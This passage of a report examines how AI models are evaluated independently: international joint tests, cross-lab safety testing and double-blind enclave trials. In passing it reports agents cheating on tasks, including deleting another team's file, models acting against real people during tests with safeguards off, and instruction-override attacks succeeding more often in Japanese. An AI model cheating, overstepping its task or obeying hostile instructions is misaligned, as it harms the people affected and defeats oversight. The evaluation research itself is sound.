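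Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. An evaluator can work through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, or read sensitive documents on the company's premises. Developers can also use temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and logs of who opened which file. Other industries already let outsiders inspect sensitive systems under similar arrangements.

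The incidents of summer 2026 support the developers' caution better than a hypothetical leak does. Outside evaluators were running models with safeguards off, and the models acted against real people and systems. But the cause in each case was an internet connection, which one evaluator had provided deliberately and another by mistake. Better containment would address this more directly than refusing access.

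The argument that disclosure would help rivals is the hardest to assess. It can be about safety as well as commerce, because publishing a research method could speed up every developer. But a redaction made for this reason could also hide something embarrassing, and outsiders usually can't tell which it is. This is a good reason to let evaluators that have seen the material comment on whether each redaction was necessary.

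Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to models and depends on developers' goodwill. An evaluator that relies on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it judges. This incentive grows as more organisations offer to test models, because a developer can choose the one it finds easiest to work with.

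It is hard to know how much this affects published results. METR and UK AISI have both published findings unfavorable to developers, but an evaluator that softened its wording to protect its access would be unlikely to disclose it.

Publication terms can reduce the problem. For the Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic could edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text, so readers can't tell what changed. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove information, but METR could disclose the removals. The second arrangement is better for readers, even though it left them with less evidence.

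Good relations with a developer may not be enough to keep access. In September, UK AISI lost early access to at least one Anthropic model, apparently at the White House's request.

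## Joint tests and repeated tests

Evaluators can get around some limits on their access by working together. A joint test also shows how far a score depends on who runs it. The international network of government institutes, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025, has published the longest series of joint tests, consisting of three exercises. The exercises used mostly public questions, and most of the models had public weights, so unequal access explains very little of the disagreement between the institutes.

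### The pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test and 89.9% in the Singaporean institute's.

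To find out why, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They had set different limits on answer length, and their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After they aligned their setups, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. More than six in ten of the failures Singapore first counted had therefore come from its setup rather than the model, which nobody could have worked out from the published percentages.

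The teams deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, to see how much the prompts mattered.

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3% |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5% |
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7% |

None of these scores is wrong. The American team spent more time improving its prompts for this test, so its score is closer to the best the model can do. The institutes found it useful to report the spread of scores across prompts, which is more informative than any one of the three scores.

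Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. Llama did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The worked examples in the prompts were in English even for questions in other languages, which may explain some of the gap.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). It mainly tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on prompts about crime, privacy and copyright, and on attempts to trick the models into breaking their rules. An AI model graded the answers,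 then people from the participating institutes graded them too.

The two kinds of grader disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common cause was answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful content. The AI grader often accepted these answers.

The Japanese institute published full counts for 400 of the Japanese prompts. The AI grader rejected 41 of one model's answers, while the human graders rejected 81. For the other model, the counts were 11 and 30. The two models rank in the same order either way, but an evaluator who relied on the AI grader would have reported at most about half as many harmful answers.

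Human grades aren't a perfect standard either. The Japanese team pointed out that the human graders could see which model had written an answer and what the AI grader had decided, which may have influenced their grades. French and English graders sometimes judged answers with similar content differently. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese answers with Canadian law in mind and found that T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe it was harmless in Canada.

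Japan and Australia also ran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. In Japan's run, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% of the time in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. Singapore had reached the same main finding, that protection against such attacks was weaker in Japanese.

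Outsiders can repeat much of this exercise because the weights, prompts and testing software are public. Vij and colleagues didn't disclose which results belong to which model, but anyone who reran the test could probably match them.

### Agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe its two parts.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. In one task, an agent was asked to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password. The larger, closed-weight model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed about 23%.

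Two AI graders judged what the agents did. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, much more than in the second exercise. Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises aren't directly comparable, because the models, risks, languages and amounts of data differed, though they think the decline in agreement is probably general. The organisers had also kept the AI graders' verdicts off the human graders' main worksheet, a change that the Japanese team's criticism supports. Disagreement may therefore have risen partly because people had been agreeing with the AI too readily before.

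A pass didn't always mean a model was safe. The Canadian team found that hidden malicious instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, apparently because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at following Farsi instructions.

The UK led the part on hacking. It worked with Australia and the EU's AI Office to test two open-weight models, called E and F, on two public sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. All three evaluators started from the same settings and then varied them one at a time.

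| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Two alternative prompts | No significant effect |
| Removing a tool | No significant effect overall; the models found simple workarounds |
| Ten attempts per task instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |
| Token limit of 5 million instead of 2.5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Temperature of 1.15 instead of 0.55 | Model E's score on Intercode fell by about 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |

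The choice of puzzles mattered more than any of these settings. Model E solved about two thirds of the Intercode puzzles and about a tenth of the Cybench ones. The result for token limits probably doesn't apply to today's models, because UK AISI has since found that higher limits do change its measurements.

Close reading of the transcripts also revealed faults in the questions. One Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every evaluator that uses that version of the task will get the same misleading failures, however good its access.

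The exercise's list of key findings also contains a mistake. It reports that Model F got worse at higher temperatures, but the detailed results show that Model E did. Seah and colleagues don't name the models, so readers can't run them to check.

Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how the Singaporean and Korean institutes later tested whether agents could finish ordinary multi-step tasks without exposing sensitive data when no attacker was involved. They chose this question because agents in the third exercise had struggled to handle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to steal it (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026).

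### British and American tests

In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested two unreleased models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each institute mostly ran its own tests, which covered more ground than running the same tests twice but gave little information about whether the two institutes would get the same scores on the same test.

UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is the most recent joint test on NIST's list. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published on 23 July, so they were working with a hosted version, and they explain that the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, whereas for the other models they had results from more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

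The main conclusion, that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, is still convincing. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in ExploitBench, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. It completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two strongest models in earlier testing.

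UK AISI and CAISI published a single set of results and didn't say which institute ran which test. Readers therefore can't tell whether either institute checked the other's work. If both had run ExploitBench separately and published both scores, the joint test would also have been a reproduction.

The two institutes had come closer to an independent check with GLM-5.2, apparently without planning to. AISI ran the model on 70 of its own hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. CAISI, using its own tests, also put GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence, since a flaw in one institute's tasks probably wouldn't affect the other's results. The agreement was easy to see because both institutes compared GLM-5.2 with the same well-known model.

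A second evaluator can also confirm one part of a claim and reject another. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but CAISI's results didn't support Z.ai's comparison of the model with Claude Opus.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other, and both published their findings on 27 August.

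Each company could use its own private tests here without publishing the questions. Readers could also compare rival models on tests that had previously covered only one company's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models or o3 to help with harmful requests, which OpenAI had no commercial reason to look for.

However, the comparison wasn't fully fair, and OpenAI acknowledged that neither company was aiming for an exact one. A company knows how to get the best out of its own models and may already have trained them to avoid the failures its tests look for.

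The results also depended on what each company valued. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more wrong answers. A scoring rule that penalises only wrong answers would favour Claude, while one that rewards correct answers might favour OpenAI's models. Evaluators with better access would still have to decide which rule is right.

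### o3 on FrontierMath

The dispute over o3's FrontierMath score, now mainly of historical interest, is a clear case of two parties with unequal access measuring what seemed to be the same thing. OpenAI had commissioned the original 300 problems from Epoch AI and owned them. It had the solutions to all but 53, which Epoch AI held back, and had agreed orally not to train on the problems.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI's score of 25% might be higher than its own 10% because OpenAI used better software around the model, allowed more computing, or ran a different subset of the problems. OpenAI's December 2024 score came from 180 problems, and Epoch AI's came from a later version of the test with 290. An OpenAI employee added that the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use. The organisers of ARC-AGI, who had also tested o3 in December, confirmed that the released model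 was different.

The problem counts limit how much of the gap the choice of subset can explain. The December model scored 25% on 180 problems, so it solved about 45. The released model solved about 29 of the 290. If the later version still contained all the original problems, the released model can't have solved more than about 29 of those 180, or 16%. At least nine of the 15 points must then have come from something else, such as the model, the computing effort or chance.

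Nobody outside OpenAI could narrow this down further, because OpenAI never released the December model. The gap also doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. Training on them would probably have helped the released model too.

Neither score measures how models perform on the current FrontierMath, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026. The best models now solve most problems in even the hardest tier.

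### One evaluator, many models

A single evaluator can avoid many of these problems by running the same test on every model. The security company Gray Swan does this in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026 and covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and Gray Swan has run it on 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

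| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large gaps are convincing. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated at least once in 16 or more of them. The small gaps are much less convincing. A model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%, so the order of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol could depend on one or two runs.

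Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so they don't end up in training data. It publishes its methods, a list of changes and the data behind its charts, which anyone may reuse. Outsiders can check its arithmetic and see whether a model's score has changed, but they can't judge whether a scenario is fair or whether Gray Swan was right to count an action as cheating. They can write their own scenarios and see whether the same models score highest, since most of the models are commercially available.

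### Reproductions and replications

| Test | Kind of repetition | What prevented a full repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, GSM8K | Reproduction by three institutes | Different code and answer limits, until the teams shared their logs |
| Language exercise, Japanese and Mandarin | Reproduction by Japan and Australia | Slightly different computing environments |
| Agent exercise, hacking | Reproduction from a shared baseline, then variations | For outsiders, the models' names |
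| Kimi K3 | None; one joint set of results | Some private tests, and American models with safeguards off |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | Replication by two institutes | Each institute used its own set of tasks |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Replication of each other's safety claims | Internal tests and relaxed safeguards |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Attempted reproduction | An unreleased model, a different subset and unknown computing effort |
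| Gray Swan's cheating test | None so far | Private scenarios |

Unequal access was a small obstacle in the network's exercises but a large one in most other cases. It also affected whether anyone could explain why results disagreed. The three institutes in the pilot traced a gap of more than six points to its cause because each could see the others' code and logs, while Epoch AI could only list possible reasons for a gap of 15 points.

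### Who runs the models

Even within a joint test, some participants have much more control than others. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined this in the network's three exercises and in twelve African evaluation projects. Their framework, called PAAI, has four parts:

- **Power** is who decides what to test and how (design authority), and who controls the computing power, data, funding and models (infrastructure authority).
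- **Access** is the terms on which an evaluator can use these resources, including how long it can keep them.
- **Adequacy** is whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform.
- **Independence** is whether the evaluator can choose its targets, publish its findings and continue its work without anyone else's approval.

For each exercise, Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten member institutes did.

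| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The two later exercises are better evidence of this than the pilot, whose report names only the three leading institutes and doesn't record what the others did. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Three other institutes that didn't lead the exercise also contributed substantially to its design, and all three ran models.

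It is less clear why Kenya and Canada didn't run any. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that either institute may have chosen its role, and that the published reports may have left out some of the work. Dividing the work can also be sensible, because results are easier to compare when one institute runs all the tests in the same way.

The division does limit what a participant can check. An institute that only grades answers can find a wrong grade, but it can't rerun the test with a corrected setup, as Singapore did in the pilot. In the agent exercise, the AI graders were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had Kiswahili speakers who could notice the errors, but it had no control over the AI graders.

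Adan and colleagues sorted the African projects into three groups. In four projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design, while Africans mainly supplied data, language skills or tasks. These include the Kenyan institute's work in the network's second and third exercises. In five projects, Africans led the design but did not control the infrastructure. One of these five, a benchmark called Uhura, tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors worked for the company. In the other three projects, African teams led the design and had at least some control over the infrastructure.

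Only two projects were highly independent, and neither was very expensive. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on advanced chips for a speech recognition study. A South African team used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers to build a set of tweets for testing how well models recognise sentiment. In a Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries, the whole analysis ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why the African hospitals had no part in the analysis.

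Adan and colleagues report that control over design alone never gave a project more than partial independence. As they acknowledge, this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The result also depends on how they classified funding. Grants and free cloud credits both run out eventually, but they treated grants as under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't withdraw a grant during the funded period, and credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

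For repeated testing, the lack of continuity may matter most. None of the five African benchmarking projects had documented computing resources for anything beyond its current work, and none had documented access to unreleased models or to the internals of closed ones. These teams can publish a good evaluation of today's models but be unable to repeat it on later ones. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

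## Trials of double-blind evaluation

Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models. With a closed model, that usually means sending questions to the developer's computers, so an evaluator has to choose between testing the model and keeping the questions secret. A double-blind evaluation is meant to remove this choice by hiding the model's weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. The term comes from medicine, where neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the treatment, but here both sides know which test is being run on which model.

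### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict using sets. Each side has private information, P, and requires some information from the other side, R. With D for the developer and E for the evaluator, there is a mutual privacy problem when neither of these overlaps is empty:

P_D ∩ R_E (what the developer wants to hide and the evaluator needs)

P_E ∩ R_D (what the evaluator wants to hide and the developer needs)

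A version of the model without safeguards is an obvious example of the first. The second is less obvious, because a developer doesn't need to know the questions. But it does want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and isn't, for example, trying to extract the model. The simplest way to get that is to watch everything the evaluator does, which reveals the questions.

A developer's promise not to keep logs only partly helps. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether this covers outside evaluations or whether an evaluator could verify it.

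Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering-wheel position, and weakened their emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect tests this way, because it usually knows when someone is testing its model.

### How an enclave keeps both secrets

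A secure enclave is a computing environment that the processor shields from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. An ordinary enclave protects one customer from a cloud company. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how to extend this protection to two organisations that each put secrets into the same enclave.

The chip maker burns unique secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

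When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An employee of the cloud company who opened the machine and read its memory would find only scrambled data.

Encryption doesn't protect the questions if the software inside the enclave sends them to the developer. So as the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, but it doesn't reveal what the software does. The full design therefore calls for public source code and a build process that always produces an identical file, so that anyone can rebuild the software and compare fingerprints. Outsiders can't do this for the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because their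 source code is closed.

The chip then signs an attestation, a report that lists the fingerprints. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. To make sure the report is new, each side supplies a random number that the report must include. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, and only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with it.

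The developer can now upload the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator can upload the questions and the code that runs the test. If the two programs have to fit together closely, the sides can exchange mock versions first, such as a fake model that accepts the same kind of input as the real one. PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the exchange. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve.

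The code that runs a leading model is often a trade secret, which makes it awkward to review. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. These operations are elementary, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none of them can send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can therefore be confident that the hidden code won't leak the questions, even without knowing what it computes. But the evaluator can't tell from the list whether the developer has uploaded the same model it sells.

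Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both of them, as agreed beforehand. It then shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary memory key. One side has to launch and pay for the enclave, but that side's only extra power is to switch the machine off.

| Step | Who or what the two sides have to trust |
|---|---|
| Hardware keys | The chip maker, to keep the secrets safe and certify only genuine chips |
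| Encrypted memory | The chip's design, to withstand whoever operates the machine |
| Measurement | The chip maker for closed firmware; for the rest, at least one honest person who rebuilds the software |
| Attestation | Their own checks, or a verification service |
| Upload | The measured software, to protect the data once it arrives |
| Approval of code | Their own reviewers |
| Hidden code | The list of permitted operations and the software that enforces it |
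| Results | The approved code, to release only what they agreed; the recipient, to report it honestly |
| Shutdown | The measured software, to leave nothing behind |

Researchers have found flaws that let an attacker break an enclave's guarantees without the chip maker's help, so Trask and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) cite several such flaws, including side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Attestation lets each side refuse a machine with a known flaw, but it can't protect them from unreported flaws.

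### The 2024 rehearsal

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for UK AISI's confidential questions, so neither organisation risked a real secret. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI.

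The team mainly wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation and approve it together. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took only 71 seconds, including transferring the files and returning the results. People spent the rest, about 96% of the total, deciding what to run and approving it. Participants also found the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without listing the certificates.

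The secrecy was deliberately incomplete. The evaluator could see the model's architecture but not its weights. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could see the code that fed the questions to the model. They give the running time as under two hours, perhaps because they counted different parts of the work.

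The model and the dataset were both public, so the trial couldn't show whether either organisation would trust the enclave with something valuable. Five questions are also far too few to evaluate a model. If GPT-2 had answered all five correctly, the Wilson interval for its true accuracy would have run from 57% to 100%.

### The Gemini trials

On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced two trials in which both sides had something real to lose. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are secret.

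The first trial used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' chatbot safety test. No model had processed these prompts before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, the auditing think tank, acted as the evaluator. It encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then graded.

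The enclave ran in Google's cloud on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The main processor used Intel's memory encryption, and Google's software served the model inside the enclave. PySyft handled the submission and approval of code.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues say little more about this second trial. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses to them.

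The trials show that a developer and an outside evaluator can carry out such a test with real secrets, which nobody appears to have done before. The paper doesn't report safety scores for either trial or how many prompts the evaluators used, so readers can't tell from the trials whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe or how it compares with any other model.

Even with scores, comparing the results with AILuminate's official grades would have been difficult, because MLCommons grades official tests with a group of AI models, while AVERI used people. The paper also labels the benchmark version 1.0 in one place and refers to version 1.4's hazard definitions in another.

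AVERI might have learned more with the same equipment by running AILuminate's practice prompts in the enclave alongside the reserve prompts and having the same staff grade both. If the two sets were equally hard, a much better result on the practice prompts would have suggested that Google had tuned the model to them. Similar results on both sets would have supported the scores that developers get on prompts they have seen.

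The choice of model also limits what the trials show. The tested model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small, fast and more than a year old, though the developers call it "frontier class". Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of it to June 2025, and Google had evaluated a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by March 2026. Google was risking much less than it would have with its best unreleased model, the kind evaluators most want to test.

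### What the evaluators had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues admit several gaps between their design and the trial with AVERI. The most important is that some of Google's proprietary code was neither inspected nor covered by the list. To check that the code used only permitted operations, the team would have had to rebuild it from parts available in public software libraries, which they judged too large an engineering task. AVERI knew about this gap and accepted it.

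The evaluators also had to trust Google's attestation. In the ideal design, each side checks the chip's signature itself, but in the trials Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google publishes the expected fingerprints for the enclave's operating system and the source code behind it, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy.

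Google owned the model, operated the cloud, vouched for the enclave and wrote the code that AVERI couldn't inspect. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and all 30 belong to organisations that took part. An attempt by an outside security team to steal dummy prompts from the same setup would provide better evidence of its security than the participants' own account.

The enclave seems to protect well against accidental contamination, because ordinary logging systems can't read its memory, but less well against a developer that deliberately hides something in the uninspected code. Google had little reason to do this in a trial that involved an old model and no published scores, but a developer whose release depended on the result might be more tempted. The announcement's statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is true only if the uninspected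 code behaved as Google said it did.

AVERI's decision was reasonable for a first trial. Even with these weaknesses, the arrangement protected the prompts better than Google's ordinary interface would have. If the enclave worked as intended, MLCommons can also reuse the prompts, because answering prompts doesn't train a model.

### Cost and scale

The paper's figure of under 5% for computing overhead comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the chip, rather than from measurements in the trials. More recent measurements are higher. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, give an overhead of 6.7% for GLM-5.1, a large open-weight model, and 11.1% for another setup. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave services, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the overhead. A 10% overhead would matter little for most safety tests.

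Model size is a harder problem. Trask and colleagues expect leading models to exceed trillions of parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model would fill at least 13 chips like the one in the trials, and running the model would take more memory. The team's next step is to link many machines into one encrypted cluster. According to the write-up of the 2024 trial, this creates a new way for information to leak, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model's design.

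In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's enclaves couldn't span several chips. By June 2026, McCann-Sayles and Verma had described a test of GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave spanning eight chips. That is much closer to the size of a leading model, although GLM-5.1's weights are public and the test didn't put anyone's secrets at risk.

People's time may be a bigger obstacle than computing speed. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, which fits the 2024 timings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those organisations use. Standard contracts and a ready-made program for running multiple-choice tests could help more than faster chips.

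### Which tests fit

A fixed set of questions suits an enclave well because the evaluator knows in advance what it will ask, the code is short, and the results are small. ARC-AGI's fully private questions and SecureBio's holdout questions on virology would be good candidates. If several developers agreed to take part, an evaluator could run one secret set on all their models without giving any of them an advantage on the next test.

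Elicitation is harder because a good evaluator reads the first answers, changes the prompts or tools, and tries again. If both sides must approve each change and each approval takes as long as it did in 2024, 20 revisions would need about nine hours of meetings. The sides could avoid much of this by approving a program that accepts any prompt as private data, though new tools would still need a review.

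A developer that can't see a test can't help to improve it. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an early audit by ARC (now METR). After reading the final report, Anthropic realised that it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the method. They reply that developers can instead give evaluators more information about the model, and that rediscovering a few things may be an acceptable trade-off for independence. This seems right for a final test. While still developing a test, an evaluator could work openly with the developer on practice items and keep the secret items for the enclave.

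Agents that use networks are a poor fit for the current design. The enclave protects the questions by preventing data from leaving, whereas AISI had given its hacking agents internet access. An evaluator could build a simulated network inside the enclave, but both sides would have to review far more software, any of which might leak data. The restriction does prevent agents from acting against real people, as some did during AISI's tests.

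Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make hacking tests safer. If a model tried to change its own weights or test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would require continuous checks while the model runs, but the fingerprints they describe record the software as it loads. They also warn that if an enclave allows remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the enclave has sent its report.

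AVERI showed that expert grading is possible, but it requires the developer to let the model's full answers leave the enclave. In the paper's diagram of the design, only aggregate results leave. Full answers are more useful to the evaluator because they can reveal a faulty question or a scoring error. They also give a dishonest evaluator more material for copying the model's abilities, though this risk is small for a few hundred answers.

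The two sides could instead put an AI grader inside the enclave. *Auditor in a Box* proposes an open-weight model that follows instructions both sides have signed and may release as little as a single yes or no. The developer could then keep the tested model's answers private too. But either side can practise on its own copy of the grader until it finds text that fools the grader. The proposal suggests choosing at random among several graders, so that a trick has to work on all of them. Its public demonstration isn't secure yet, because anyone can sign in as either party. AI graders also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them, as the international network's joint tests showed.

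Classified questions need the strongest protection because a government can't take back what a leaked question reveals about its intelligence. MLCommons, by contrast, can replace a leaked AILuminate prompt. Isaac and colleagues, and Beers and Toner, see government tests as an important use for enclaves. But a government would have to trust closed firmware and hardware that researchers have broken before. Because hosting an enclave doesn't let the host read its contents, the government could run it in its own secure building. The developer would then have to trust that the government couldn't extract the weights from a machine in its possession.

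### Other designs

Enclaves aren't the only way to protect a test, and some alternatives don't depend on a chip maker.

| Design | Are the items hidden from the developer? | Are the weights hidden from the evaluator? | What the secrecy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Yes | Yes | Chip maker and reviewed software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No, in the designs that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed | Yes | Mathematics |
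| Secure multi-party computation | Yes | Yes | Mathematics |
| Hashed answer key | Only the answers | Yes | Answers that are hard to guess |
| Pour Demain's design | Yes | Yes, but the evaluator sees some internal signals | Chip maker and limits on what leaves |

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the weights. This would help when evaluators suspect that a developer has swapped the model. But Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. The two schemes that Bucknall and colleagues examined also assume that the developer can see the whole test, so they protect the developer's weights but not the evaluator's test.

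Secure multi-party computation lets two parties keep their material hidden from each other. They exchange encrypted messages and learn only the final result. In principle this works for any computation, but *Auditor in a Box* warns that the extra computing and communication can be prohibitive. This overhead is especially high for large language models, which perform billions of operations for every word.

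Hashed answer keys require far fewer resources. In *Hashmarks*, a 2023 proposal that Bucknall and colleagues cite, the test's owner publishes the questions with a hash of each correct answer. Anyone can hash a model's answer and check whether it matches the published hash, but can't work backwards from the hash to the correct answer.

Hashing protects only answers that are hard to guess. A virology question with ten statements, as in SecureBio's test, has 1,024 possible selections, so an attacker could hash them all and look for the match. Even with a deliberately slow hash that took one second, this would take at most about 17 minutes per question. Long, unusual answers are safer, but a correct answer worded slightly differently would not match. The questions are also public, so the method can't be used for questions that are themselves hazardous.

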